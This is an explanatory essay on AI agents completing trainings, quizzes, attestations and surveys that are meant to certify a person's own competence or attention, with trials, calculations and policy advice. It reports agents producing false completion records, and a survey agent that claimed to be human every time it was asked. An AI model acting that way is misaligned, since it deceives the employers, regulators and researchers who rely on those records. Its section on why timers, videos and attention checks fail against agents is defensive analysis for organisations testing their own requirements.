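# AI agents that complete tasks meant to certify a person's own competence or attention

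## What exams, trainings and signatures are evidence of

Employers, universities, licensing boards and regulators often need to know things about a person that they cannot observe directly, such as whether a nurse can work out a drug dose or whether a builder sat through the fall-protection briefing. Usually they set the person a task and record its completion. A certifying task is one whose completion others treat as evidence about the person who did it. Exams and mandatory trainings are certifying tasks. So are attestations, which are formal statements by a named person that something is true ("I have read and understood this policy"), and sign-offs, which record a named person's approval of a document, decision or piece of work. All of them depend on the named person having done the task. AI agents, systems that act in software for a user, can now do many of these tasks in that person's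 place.

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer requires its assembly workers to pass an online safety course. One worker gives an AI agent the link and tells it to complete the course. The agent plays the videos and answers the quiz, and the company's records then list her as trained, with a date and a score. The entry would look the same if she had done the course herself. Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training*, a post on a blog for corporate compliance officers, gives the aircraft manufacturer as a hypothetical example and guesses that its insurers would be livid.

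There is little reporting on real cases. Scoop Upworthy's *Manager pushed workers to use AI for every problem* retells a Reddit post from May 2026 in which an employee had Claude, Anthropic's AI, complete a whole course on HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical data. The story is second-hand and unverified. According to HR Brew's *Are AI agents taking your employee compliance trainings?* (2025), the training vendor Ethena thought in August 2025 that few employees were doing this, even though it had just watched ChatGPT's agent get through several vendors' courses.

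A case that didn't involve AI shows what a false training record can lead to. The New York City Department of Investigation (DOI)'s *Statements from Manhattan District Attorney Bragg and DOI Commissioner Strauber on Sentencing* (2025) describes Valor Security & Investigations, a New York company, as a sham safety school. Valor sold certificates to construction workers it had not trained, and one of them, Ivan Frias, fell to his death from the 15th floor of a site. Documented's *NYC Company That Faked Worker Safety Training Makes National List* (2024) reported that Valor had filed paperwork certifying that Frias had completed a ten-hour course, most of it on fall protection. When DOI announced the indictment, it said Valor had given cards to about 20,000 people, each card representing 40 hours of required training. The company and its president later pleaded guilty to ten counts of offering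 a false instrument, among other charges, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side. Here the school falsified the record. A worker who had an agent complete the training would be the one falsifying it, and might be deceiving the employer, but a site manager who checked the card would be equally misled.

### Competence, attention, presence and responsibility

A completed task can show that someone is competent, paid attention, was present, or accepted responsibility. Many tasks show several of these at once, so people rarely distinguish them. The distinction matters here because delegation, having someone or something else do a task that is recorded as one's own, weakens each kind of evidence differently.

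Competence is the ability to do a task to the standard a job requires. A hospital that tests its nurses on dose calculation every year wants evidence of competence, and patients rely on that evidence without knowing the test exists. Employers rely on degrees in a similar way because they never see the coursework. In its guidance on agentic AI, McMaster University warns that students' performance on practice and low-stakes work may no longer match their readiness for high-stakes assessments.

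Certifying a person's attention means certifying only that they took in some material, not that they can use it. When the FBI introduced new rules for its domestic investigations in December 2008, it required 16.5 hours of classroom training and then an open-book test, to make sure that staff understood how much the rules mattered. Passing an open-book test is weak evidence that someone has learned the rules, but fairly good evidence that they consulted them. By September 2010 the Justice Department had acknowledged that a "significant number" of employees had cheated on the test (Police Magazine, 2010). Employers are the ones who most often rely on evidence of attention. Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI*, describes a company whose staff had to take a five-hour course on AI or fall short in their performance reviews. Researchers who pay people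 to fill in surveys also rely on attention, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that some commercial agents could complete a survey meant for human respondents.

Presence means that the person was there. Regulators sometimes require it explicitly. The cadmium rule from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires employers to set up a training programme on the toxic metal and "ensure employee participation in the program". Dozens of OSHA's standards include training duties, and the list in OSHA (2015) includes asbestos, forklifts, logging and commercial diving. The records matter most after something has gone wrong. OSHA advises employers to document all safety training partly because an accident investigator will soon ask, "Was the injured employee trained to do the job?"

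Acceptance of responsibility differs from the others because it need not involve knowing anything. An employee who ticks "I have read and understood this policy" may have read none of it, but the employer still gets a statement to hold her to, which a court or disciplinary panel can use later. Radical Compliance's *More on AI Agents Taking Employee Training* suggests adding a declaration to each course in which employees certify that they are not using AI. According to the post, this won't necessarily stop anyone. The declaration does give the employer grounds to discipline offenders it finds. Sign-offs are usually taken as evidence of attention too. An engineer who approves a drawing takes responsibility for it, and everyone who later relies on it assumes that she looked at it.

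If the aircraft worker has fifteen years' experience and knows the safety rules by heart, the record of her course is accurate about her competence but false about her attention and presence. That may be tolerable to an insurer worried about accidents, but probably not to a regulator whose rule requires participation. If the agent also ticked the declaration at the end, it is unclear whether she accepted anything, though the law may still hold her to it.

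### How an agent differs from a ghostwriter or a chatbot

Most of these tasks now happen on a learning platform, such as Canvas, Blackboard or Moodle, which delivers courses and records completions. The course itself is often a separate package of files. For instance, the US Office of Personnel Management's *2026 AI Training* page offers an AI course for federal employees as downloads in SCORM, a standard format that platforms can load. As the learner clicks through, the course sends the platform a completion status and perhaps a quiz score, which the platform stores under whichever account is logged in. The record therefore shows which account completed the course. Before agents, it was usually safe to assume that the account's owner had done the work.

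An AI agent opens pages, reads, clicks, types and submits. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways agents do this. Some work from a text version of the page in which the surrounding software has given every button and field an identifier. The language model replies with an action, such as a click on element 1582, and the software carries it out. Other agents work from an image of the page and choose the screen coordinates at which to click or type. Both kinds repeat the process on each new page until the task is done. A chatbot only returns text. According to the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a chatbot will write an email for you, whereas an agent can also send it and watch for replies.

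Contract cheating, which is much older than chatbots or AI agents, means having a third party, often a paid one, complete assessed work and then submitting it as one's own. The student sends the writer the question, the writer sends back a file, and the student uploads it. A second person therefore knows about the cheating, and there are probably messages and a payment. Using a chatbot removes the second person, but the student still has to open the assignment, copy out the question and paste in the answer, so she has at least seen the task.

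An agent works inside the person's own account, so the finished work appears where her own would and she doesn't have to copy anything over. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills, who teaches writing at a community college, imagines a student telling a browser to log in to Canvas and complete everything due that day. Such a student might never find out what the assignments were. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) says that agents use the student's account and credentials, so they "look identical to normal student activity". That is a little too strong if it means that agents leave no technical trace. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded how several agents operated test pages and found that most favoured the keyboard over the mouse, though one moved more like a person. But collecting such traces takes special effort,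 and an ordinary completion record doesn't include them.

People delegated whole trainings before AI agents existed. Executives had assistants take their courses, and engineers wrote scripts to click through the slides, according to both Radical Compliance and Ethena's *Is your mandatory training so bad*. Those methods required rank or programming skill, whereas delegating to an agent takes only a two-sentence prompt and involves no accomplice who might tell someone.

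### What a pass is worth

How much damage delegation does to a test as evidence of competence depends on a few quantities, and a short calculation shows how they fit together. Let c be the share of test-takers who are competent and p the rate at which they pass. The others, a share 1 − c, pass at a rate q when they take the test unaided. Some fraction d of these others delegate to an agent, which passes at a rate a. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who passed is competent is:

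**cp / (cp + (1 − c)(da + (1 − d)q))**

The probability that someone who passed is competent is the number of competent people who pass divided by the total number of people who pass. That total also includes incompetent people whose agent passed for them and incompetent people who got lucky.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 workers are competent (c = 0.8). Competent workers and agents both pass 95% of the time (p = a = 0.95), and incompetent workers without help pass 20% of the time (q = 0.2). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If nobody delegates, 760 competent and 40 incompetent workers pass, so a worker who passes has a 95% chance of being competent. If half of the 200 incompetent workers delegate, 95 of them pass, along with 20 of the 100 who don't delegate, so the number of incompetent workers who pass rises from 40 to 115.

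| Share of the incompetent who delegate (d) | Workers who pass, of 1,000 | Incompetent workers the test stops, of 200 | Chance that a passer is competent | The same chance if only half of all workers are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 160 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 875 | 85 | 87% | 62% |
| 1 | 950 | 10 | 80% | 50% |

At d = 1, neither a pass nor a fail gives any information about a worker's competence. Of the people who pass, 80% are competent, the same share as among all workers before the test. Of the 50 who fail, 40 are competent, which is also 80%. Meanwhile, the pass rate has risen from 80% to 95%, so a training manager who watches only that number would think things were going well.

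The result also depends heavily on q. If the quiz is so easy that 90% of incompetent workers pass it unaided, a worker who passed was only 81% likely to be competent even before anyone delegated. That is one point better than no test, so agents can make the result only slightly less informative. HRMorning's *How Agentic AI in Training Is Shifting HR Oversight in 2026* similarly argues that completion never guaranteed understanding. Retakes also raise q, since three independent attempts turn a 20% chance of passing into 49%. The loss is therefore largest for tests that used to separate competent workers from incompetent ones well. This fits Radical Compliance's view that the real worry is difficult training, in safety protocols or medical procedures, more than the annual ethics course.

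If agents pass more often than competent people do, a pass can even be weak evidence against a person's competence. If agents always pass (a = 1) and every incompetent person delegates to one, the chance that someone who passed is competent drops to 79%, just under the starting share of competent people.

For simplicity, the model treats competence as all or nothing, gives everyone one attempt and assumes that nobody catches a delegated pass. It also assumes that competent people take the test themselves, which doesn't affect this calculation if agents pass at the same rate as they do. Ordinary surveys don't measure d. Fortune (2026), for example, reported a survey in which 32.5% of 2,037 US workers admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, but that figure covers both competent and incompetent people, and AI-generated work of any kind.

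The assumption most likely to mislead is that delegation doesn't change c. That is reasonable for an exam, which only measures what people already know. But a training is supposed to raise c, and someone who delegates it learns nothing. Suppose half of the 1,000 workers know the material beforehand, and the course would raise that to 80%. Now suppose half of all the workers delegate, regardless of whether they already know the material. Of the 500 who take the course, 400 end up competent, and 380 of those pass, along with 20 of the other 100. Agents pass the course for 475 of the 500 who delegate, and only half of those 475 know the material. In total 875 workers pass, the same number as in the middle row of the table, but the chance that a passer is competent is 71% instead of the table's 87%. An employer looking only at the pass rate could not tell the two situations apart.

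When a course record is meant to certify attention or presence, and everyone's course is marked complete, the share of records that are true is the share of people who did the course themselves. A harder quiz won't change that share unless it also stops the agents.

These percentages describe groups, which is enough for an insurer setting a premium, but an accident investigator needs to know about one injured worker. Ethena, which sells training and stands to gain from this concern, reasonably argues that doubt over whether an employee took a course can undermine an investigation or a disciplinary case. That doubt extends to workers who did the course themselves, because their completion records look the same as those of workers who had an agent do it.

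## Deciding which tasks a person must do themselves

An organisation that wants trustworthy records can start by requiring fewer of them. The US Army required too many long before AI agents existed. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 count in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers could seldom report that a unit had skipped something, so they chose which requirements to meet and which only to report as met. After talking with scores of officers, Wong and Gerras concluded that many had become "ethically numb", and they recommended restraint in adding requirements. AI agents make such overload harder to notice, because they can complete every requirement and nobody has to complain.

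An employer, university or licensing board can sort its certifying tasks by asking four questions about each one:

- What does completion establish: competence, attention, presence or acceptance of responsibility?
- Who relies on the record, and what would they do differently without it?
- What happens if the record is false?
- Will the person later have to act without the agent?

People outside the organisation that created a record may rely on it. Smyth (2025), a British health minister, said in a parliamentary answer, *NHS*, that 262 NHS organisations have signed an agreement to recognise each other's mandatory training. A false record at one hospital can therefore mislead another.

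An organization should drop a task if no law requires a record of its completion and nobody would act differently without one. If people only need the work done, and the person will have an agent whenever it matters, the organization should openly allow delegation and note it in the record. If someone relies on a fact about the person but can tolerate some false records, the organization should keep the task and verify a sample. It should require supervised performance if a single false record could get someone hurt or break a legal commitment, or if the person must act alone where mistakes are serious. Many courses combine several tasks, and it helps to sort each one separately.

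Sampling takes little work because most records go unchecked. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that instructors of large courses grade a random subset of submissions in depth each week and tell students so, because the chance of being selected keeps them engaged. This may well deter some students from delegating their work to agents. But an organisation that checks a random 10% of its records will directly catch about 10% of the false ones at best, so it should sample only if it could tolerate missing the rest.

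Supervision is worth paying for, roughly, when it costs less than the losses it prevents. Let f be the share of records that would otherwise be false, L the average loss from a false record, and k the extra cost of supervising one person. If supervision prevents all false records, it is worth paying for when fL > k. For example, if 10% of records would be false and supervision costs $50 per person, the average loss from a false record must exceed $500. Georgia's guidance sorts courses mainly by class size and by how likely students are to avoid doing the work themselves, which is closer to f than to L. It also says that graduate and professional students are less likely to avoid the work, but that genuine mastery matters more for them. An organisation that considered only f would therefore probably supervise the wrong people.

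L includes any legal damage from the false record, plus the difference between a worker who did the training and one who didn't. If the course teaches nothing, that difference is zero.

### Whether mandatory training changes behaviour

Much of the evidence on security training concerns phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and recorded who clicked. All the employees had to take an online security course every year. The researchers found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. Each additional 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, a tiny difference, whereas the odds would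 be expected to rise if the training helped and its effect faded. This part of the study wasn't randomised, and it compared recent training with older training, so it can't show how people who had never taken the course would do.

The study also tested "embedded" training, which appears when someone clicks on a fake email, in a randomised trial. Staff who clicked saw one of four training pages or, in the control group, a bare error page. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on one about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them.

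Among people who received an interactive version, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. Ho and colleagues lean towards attributing this to learning, because finishing the static version brought no such benefit. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, so the people who finished may already have been more careful.

Two other phishing studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 fake emails sent to university faculty and staff. Clicking on one, which opened a training page, raised the chance of clicking on the next by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages with emotional framing or an explicit appeal to report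 suspicious emails largely removed the increase.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from compulsory training. At 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company, employees who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the whole workforce of about 1,300 was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Success rates for individual emails also ranged from 0% to 36%, so much of the decline could have come from later emails being easier to recognise as fake.

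The US military has already cut back on mandatory training. The Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025) ordered officials to link mandatory training directly to warfighting or to consolidate it, run it less often or eliminate it. The Navy now requires cybersecurity training every three years for military personnel but still requires it every year for civilians and contractors. The Army had recently chosen a five-year interval, according to DefenseScoop. An expert quoted in Tech.co's *US DoD Will Cut Back on Mandatory Cybersecurity Training* called annual training "critical" and predicted that eliminating it would weaken security. Ho and colleagues' hospital results give little support to an annual schedule in particular, but they didn't set out to test three-year gaps or abolition.

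Some other requirements look much more useful. In 2017 Ontario made standardised training for working at heights mandatory in construction. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Worker injuries due to falls from heights declined* (2023), the rate of fall-from-height injuries that kept people off work was 19% lower in 2017–19 than in 2012–14, against a 6% decline in other provinces. Falls that the training didn't target, such as falls down stairs, rose 12% in Ontario. The institute estimates that the reduction amounted to four fewer deaths and 320 fewer lost-time injuries over three years. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in Ontario construction may explain part of the decline, but a general improvement in safety wouldn't explain why the other falls increased. The 300 workers who responded to a survey two years after their training had kept up their safer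 practices even though their knowledge had faded, so a quiz then would have understated the benefit.

There is also evidence that an exam's content can affect conduct. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied a 2010 change to the US investment adviser exam that shifted coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. Among advisers with the same employer in the same location and year, those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. This is encouraging for qualifying exams, but it may not apply to yearly slideshow training.

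Comcare (2024), an Australian government workplace-safety agency, reviewed 14 studies of workplace interventions for harassment. According to its full report, six studies of training found benefits, including more knowledge, more confidence in reporting and less unwanted sexual conduct. Training was less effective on its own, especially where the workplace culture overlooked harassment. Few organisations evaluate their own programmes. Perry's *A Brief Review of Prevention Program Evaluation in Institutions of Higher Education* suggests that institutions may worry that finding a programme ineffective would put them at risk.

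Delegating some courses to an agent therefore does much more harm than delegating others. If an agent had taken the hospital's annual security course for some of its staff, the hospital would probably have lost little protection against phishing. But a construction worker in Ontario who skipped the heights training would have missed instruction that seems to prevent deaths.

### What a dull course is still good for

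Ethena, the vendor that watched ChatGPT's agent complete compliance courses, argues that employees delegate training because it is boring or irrelevant. It recommends better material and a test-out option, which lets people skip a course if they pass a quiz. Ethena says that an average of 80% of its customers' employees pass the quiz and save 45 to 60 minutes each, or 600 to 800 hours in a company of 1,000. The pass rate may mean that most people already knew the material and the full course was wasting their time, or that the quiz is easy. Ethena also admits that an agent could ace the quiz.

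Ethena sells both remedies, and its advice not to focus on technology-based prevention steers customers towards them. Other vendors have a different incentive. One told Radical Compliance that an agent probably couldn't complete its courses, or that using one wouldn't be worth the effort. A buyer should check both vendors' claims independently.

England's health service, which does not sell courses, has adopted something similar to test-out. NHS England's *Mandatory learning policy [framework]* (2025) is a template for local employers. Staff periodically demonstrate competence, for instance through an online or practical assessment or a drill, and take the course only if they fail or the content is new. A local oversight group can add or remove locally mandated topics, and each year it must set out how much staff time training will take and what measurable improvement to expect. The title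 of NHS England's *Action needed to save up to 200,000 days of staff time* gives the saving it hopes for. The template also allows self-declaration for some topics, and an agent could complete a self-declaration in seconds.

Test-out puts nearly all the evidence into a short quiz. If nobody watches the quiz, test-out makes delegating even easier. But a ten-minute quiz costs far less to supervise than an hour-long course, so test-out also lowers k and may make supervision affordable for tasks that would otherwise only get a sample check.

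Defenders of dull training reasonably reply that employers never required it only for learning. The training also tells employees what the rules are, helps justify disciplining those who break them, and gives the employer something to show a court or regulator. Ethena itself points out that many organisations must provide training under settlements, industry regulation or the law. An employer can't drop a legally required course just because nobody learns from it.

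Where no law requires the course, this reply justifies only a much shorter one. To give notice of a rule, an employer needs a clear message and a record that the employee received it, which a one-page summary can provide. A chief of staff at Zendesk, an Ethena customer, told the company's subject experts that employees were not going to read their 45 slides. Delegation further weakens the case for the long version, since an employee whose agent took the course may never have seen the rule. Radical Compliance recommends comparing training results with control failures and misconduct allegations. If scores rise while the failures continue, the employer has some evidence that its training doesn't work.

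### When skill with an agent is enough

Someone who will always work with an agent arguably needs to show only that she can get good results with one. It would be odd, for example, to test an analyst on formatting reports by hand if she will never do so at work. The University of Georgia's guidance partly reflects this view. It recommends that AI policies in professional courses mirror professional practice, and suggests tasks in which students direct an AI to solve a problem in their field and then critique its answer. This is a good argument for open delegation when the agent will be available whenever the work comes up and someone will catch its errors before they do harm.

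The argument fails for people who may have to work during an outage. A nurse who normally calculates doses with an agent must still calculate them when the network goes down, and she can't learn the method in time.

Emergencies leave even less time, and a pilot whose cabin is losing pressure can't stop to ask an agent how to put on an oxygen mask. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, at about 14,830 feet, and the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The crew carried out the emergency procedures and returned safely to Portland. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB nonetheless recommended encouraging airlines to give crews hands-on training with each type of oxygen system in their fleets, including how to keep communicating with masks on.

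The argument also fails when the person's job is to check the agent. Georgia's guidance claims that students who score an AI's evaluations must do the evaluation themselves, and that this makes further delegation "circular and self-defeating". Checking the AI's evaluations does require knowing how to evaluate, but a student can still hand the scoring to a second agent.

A joint test of person and agent also reveals little about the person. Suppose the agent answers 95% of questions correctly, and the person corrects a share r of its mistakes without changing any correct answers. Together they score 0.95 + 0.05r on average. Someone who accepts every answer averages 95%, and someone who corrects every mistake scores 100%. On a 40-question test, that is a difference of two questions, and it shrinks as agents improve. An examiner who wants to know r has to measure it directly, by giving the person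 work that contains known mistakes and making sure no other agent helps review it.

### Four cases worked through

| Task | What the record should establish | Who relies on it | If the record is false | Must the person act without an agent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harassment course | Attention, notice of the rules | Employer, investigators, colleagues | Weaker discipline, less prepared staff | Yes, in conversation | Keep and verify by sample |
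| Anti-money-laundering training under a settlement | Attention, competence | Regulator | Possible breach of the settlement | Often, when checking automated alerts | Supervise |
| Aircraft assembly safety training | Competence | Co-workers, insurers, passengers | Injury or a crash | Yes | Supervise |
| "Read and understood" click | Notice, acceptance of responsibility | Employer, perhaps a court | A dispute over what the employee knew | Usually not | Allow delegation openly |

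The harassment course is the hardest to decide. Comcare's review gives some reason to think that training helps, and local law may require it, but one false record rarely does much damage. The employer could shorten the course by letting staff test out of material they already know, and have someone talk for ten minutes with each of a random 5% of staff. Ethena's chief executive suggests using difficult situations, such as someone persistently asking out a colleague, which would suit these conversations well. If the workplace tolerates harassment, the employer would probably do better to spend the money on the complaints system first.

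Radical Compliance describes a hypothetical settlement in which a company with widespread money-laundering failures agrees to train large numbers of employees, and must then convince a regulator that agents didn't take the courses. Even a useless course is worth supervising here, because a false record could break the agreement. If supervising everyone is impractical, the company could ask the regulator to accept sampling for most staff, and supervise those who open accounts or review suspicious transactions. If software screens the transactions, the reviewers should have to find cases it missed. The company should get any such arrangement in writing before the training starts.

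An accident on an Alaska Airlines flight offers a lesson about training for aircraft assembly, though it had nothing to do with AI. Investigators never found four bolts that should have secured the panel that came off. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its process of removing parts and documenting the removal. It recommended that Boeing use structured on-the-job training, in which trainers grade workers' progress and determine their competence, and archive the results. An online course could still introduce the rules, but the record of a worker's competence should come from someone who watches them do the job. A worker with fifteen years' experience could skip the course by passing a test on the factory floor. Boeing also had to make its written instructions clearer, which supervised training would not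 have done.

When employees click to acknowledge a policy, the wording they agree to matters more than whether anyone supervises the click. Most employers can replace "I have read and understood this policy" with a record that the policy reached the employee and applies to her. That record stays true even if her agent opens the message, summarises the policy and acknowledges receipt. Where a law or regulator requires her own statement, she has to make it herself. If a rule is dangerous to misunderstand, such as when to shut off a machine, the employer should take it out of the policy document and have her show that she can follow it.

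## Testing whether an agent can complete the task

An organisation that requires people to do a task themselves needs to find out whether an agent could do it for them. In a realistic test, the agent gets what an employee or student would give it, a login and a short instruction, and works without help until the platform marks the task complete. Few published trials go that far, and most show either that an AI can answer the questions or that it can operate the platform.

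### Whole courses

OpenAI released ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, and Ethena's engineers soon tried it on compliance courses from several vendors, including Ethena's. Radical Compliance describes a recording of one trial, in which the user gives the agent the address of an anti-harassment course and tells it to start. The agent waits for a video to load, plays it and answers questions about it, changing one answer from "no" to "yes" before submitting. Ethena found the problem "widespread" across the vendors it tested, according to HR Brew. Ethena's later post, *Do AI agents need a speak up culture too?*, says that an agent can also attest to policies.

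Neither HR Brew nor Radical Compliance reports how many courses the agent attempted, what it scored or how often it failed. The trials therefore show that an ordinary agent could finish some real courses in 2025, but not how reliably. Radical Compliance also doesn't quote any test results from the rival vendor that thought its own courses were too complicated for an agent.

In February 2026 Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old entrepreneur, released Einstein, an agent for doing students' coursework. According to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, its website said it would attend lectures, write papers and log in to Canvas to take tests and join discussions. A journalist at The Atlantic enrolled in a free online course in introductory statistics and had Einstein take it. In less than an hour Einstein had finished all eight modules and seven quizzes, and the journalist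 had barely read the course website. The agent took one of the quizzes 15 times and ended with a perfect score.

This is probably the clearest public evidence that an agent can finish a whole course, but it comes from one run on one self-paced course. It doesn't show much about how an agent would do in classes where students have to keep up a discussion for weeks. Paliwal withdrew Einstein after several cease-and-desist letters, including one from the company that owns Canvas.

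Einstein's 15 attempts are more informative than its perfect score. With 15 attempts, the 20% chance of passing in the earlier example rises to 96%, so almost any person or agent can pass a quiz that allows unlimited attempts. Einstein might well have failed the course if it had allowed only three.

### Quizzes and written assignments

Two educators tested Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI agent. Mills used it in a free Canvas account unconnected to her college and reports that it "jumped right into completing quizzes", but she doesn't give scores. Norman (2025) logged in to Brightspace, another learning platform, opened a quiz in his own practice course and asked Comet for the answers. It got every question right in about a minute, including one about a screenshot. Norman calls the questions "pretty dumb", although their odd wording took some parsing.

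Norman did the navigating himself, so his trial mostly tested whether an AI that can see the page knows the answers. This hardly matters for a one-page quiz, which takes a few seconds to open, but it would matter a lot for a 40-page course.

The main evidence on harder material is the judgement of an MIT committee (2026) that spent five months studying AI in teaching. It concluded that AI can already give credible or reasonable answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including proofs, essays and programming. The committee did not report a scored trial. It was writing about generative AI in general, so its conclusion doesn't show that an agent could find, complete and submit the assignments alone. But MIT's coursework is unusually demanding, so a model that can answer its assignments can probably also answer a workplace quiz.

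The New York Times reported on 10 August 2026 that some American students were handing whole online courses to agents. The students scroll on their phones or play games while the agent works, according to a Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026). According to *Six Words and a Login* (rawveg, 2026), an essay written with AI assistance, the newspaper also tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly, and none of them refused to write a paper for a student. The essay treats the reporting as proof that a student can simply tell an agent to log in and complete a quiz. The trials by Ethena and Mills make that believable, but the paper-writing test doesn't establish it, because a chatbot can write a paper without opening a learning platform.

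### Attention checks

Trainings that certify attention often include traps, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer or a question about the paragraph above. Survey researchers use the same devices, which they call attention checks, and have published much more detailed tests of agents than training vendors have.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education, and ran it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research. Some checks tested whether respondents followed instructions, understood what they had read or could reason about it, and others asked them to promise to pay attention. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time. It could also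 process videos by transcribing the sound and describing still images.

Westwood built this agent specially and gave it a prompt of about 500 words, so an employee who types one sentence into a browser may get a different result. But the agent ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and current models are much more capable.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, researchers tested commercial browser agents with ordinary instructions in February 2026. They used three versions of a five-minute survey about drones. With the instruction "Fill out the survey for me", each agent completed this many of ten runs:

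| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks people not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most of these failures came from refusals or blocked pasting, not from the difficulty of the questions. Gemini refused every time because the consent form implied that the survey needed human answers. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so it got stuck when the page blocked pasting. Claude refused half the time on the ordinary survey, but completed nine runs out of ten when the instruction also gave an opinion about new technology. Across all the instructions the researchers tried, the request not to use AI stopped Claude in all 30 runs and Perplexity's agent in 23 of 30.

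Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for checks that still distinguish agents from people. They tested 12 checks on 211 people who took a survey in person and on three commercial agents (Comet, Manus and OpenAI's browser, Atlas). Only five flagged more than 40% of the agents' responses and fewer than 2% of the people's, and the ordinary attention check was not among them. The five used features such as how answers were typed, hidden text and tasks too hard for most people. The study counted only runs in which the agent finished the survey, so it can't show how often Atlas finishes.

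### Why timers, videos and quizzes don't stop agents

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that survey researchers designed their existing safeguards for people who were inattentive or had misunderstood something. The same is true of most online training. A course records an output, such as a click or a correct answer, that its designer assumes an inattentive person would have trouble producing. An agent can produce most of these outputs without the person being there.

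A timer keeps the "next" button disabled for, say, four minutes to encourage the learner to read the page. An agent waits out the timer while the employee who delegated the course does something else, so the delay burdens only the people who take the course honestly. Click-to-continue buttons are even weaker, because agents are built to click. A record that a video played to the end doesn't show that a person watched it. The agent in Ethena's recording waited for the video and played it like any other user.

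Comprehension questions require someone or something to process the material, but the course has usually just displayed the answer, and language models are especially good at finding answers in a text. Harder questions may cause more trouble for people than for agents. In Zhang and colleagues' study, more than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the checks, which made those checks useless for identifying agents.

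Reflective prompts ask for something only the learner should know, such as a time she dealt with an angry customer. But an agent can make up an answer, and a grader who has never worked with her can't tell. Westwood's agent kept its invented details consistent. Answering as an 88-year-old grandmother, it said it had three children and spent no time at children's sports events because the three were grown. Mills's online writing course includes personal experience, student choice and assignments about the writing process, but she expects an agent could complete much of it.

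Adding more barriers of the same kind doesn't help much. If each of ten barriers independently stopped an agent 1% of the time, the agent would get through all ten in about 90% of runs. A check is harder to delegate if it depends on something the agent can't supply through the browser, such as a supervisor watching the person or a colleague who was there when the customer complained.

The one-sentence request not to use AI stopped more runs than blocking copy and paste did. Training providers should probably add one, since it takes almost no effort. But such requests work only while AI companies train their agents to respect them, and Westwood's agent claimed to be human every time it was asked to identify itself.

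### Running the test

An organisation can test its own requirement without much technical skill. Suppose the aircraft manufacturer wants to know whether an agent can complete its one-hour safety course. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Create a dummy account.** The account should belong to no real employee and give access only to a copy of the course, with the same timers, question bank and limit on attempts. The manufacturer should delete the completion records afterwards, so that no false certificate survives. If another body owns the course or exam, it needs that body's permission first.
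2. **Choose current agents.** Two or three that employees can easily get are enough to start with. The list should include any agent the company itself provides.
3. **Write a plain instruction.** "Complete this course for me" is about what an employee would type. Because wording changed Claude's results so much, it's worth trying a second version, but the tester shouldn't coach the agent on the material.
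4. **Run each agent about ten times.** Three agents and a one-hour course make roughly 30 hours of running time, much of which needs only occasional checking.
5. **Record every run.** The record should include the date and version of the agent, whether the platform marked the course complete, the score, the number of quiz attempts, the time taken, any human help, and where and why a run stopped.
6. **Have some employees take the course too.** Ten or so volunteers will show whether a barrier that stops the agent also stops people.
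7. **Repeat the test after each major model release**, and whenever the course or platform changes.

Testing with a dummy account protects people as well as records, because nobody has to share a real login. Students had to give Einstein access to their Canvas accounts through their university login. A philosopher and data scientist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* called this "extremely dangerous", because the same login gives access to a student's email and financial-aid portal. An employee's login may give access to even more.

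The tester should record human help in minutes, because a yes or no would hide how much work the person did. A worker who has to spend three minutes of a 60-minute course logging in and closing pop-up windows has still delegated 95% of it. If she has to answer half the quiz herself, the agent is closer to a study aid. The tester should also decide before the first run how much help still counts as delegation, to avoid adjusting the limit later to excuse the result.

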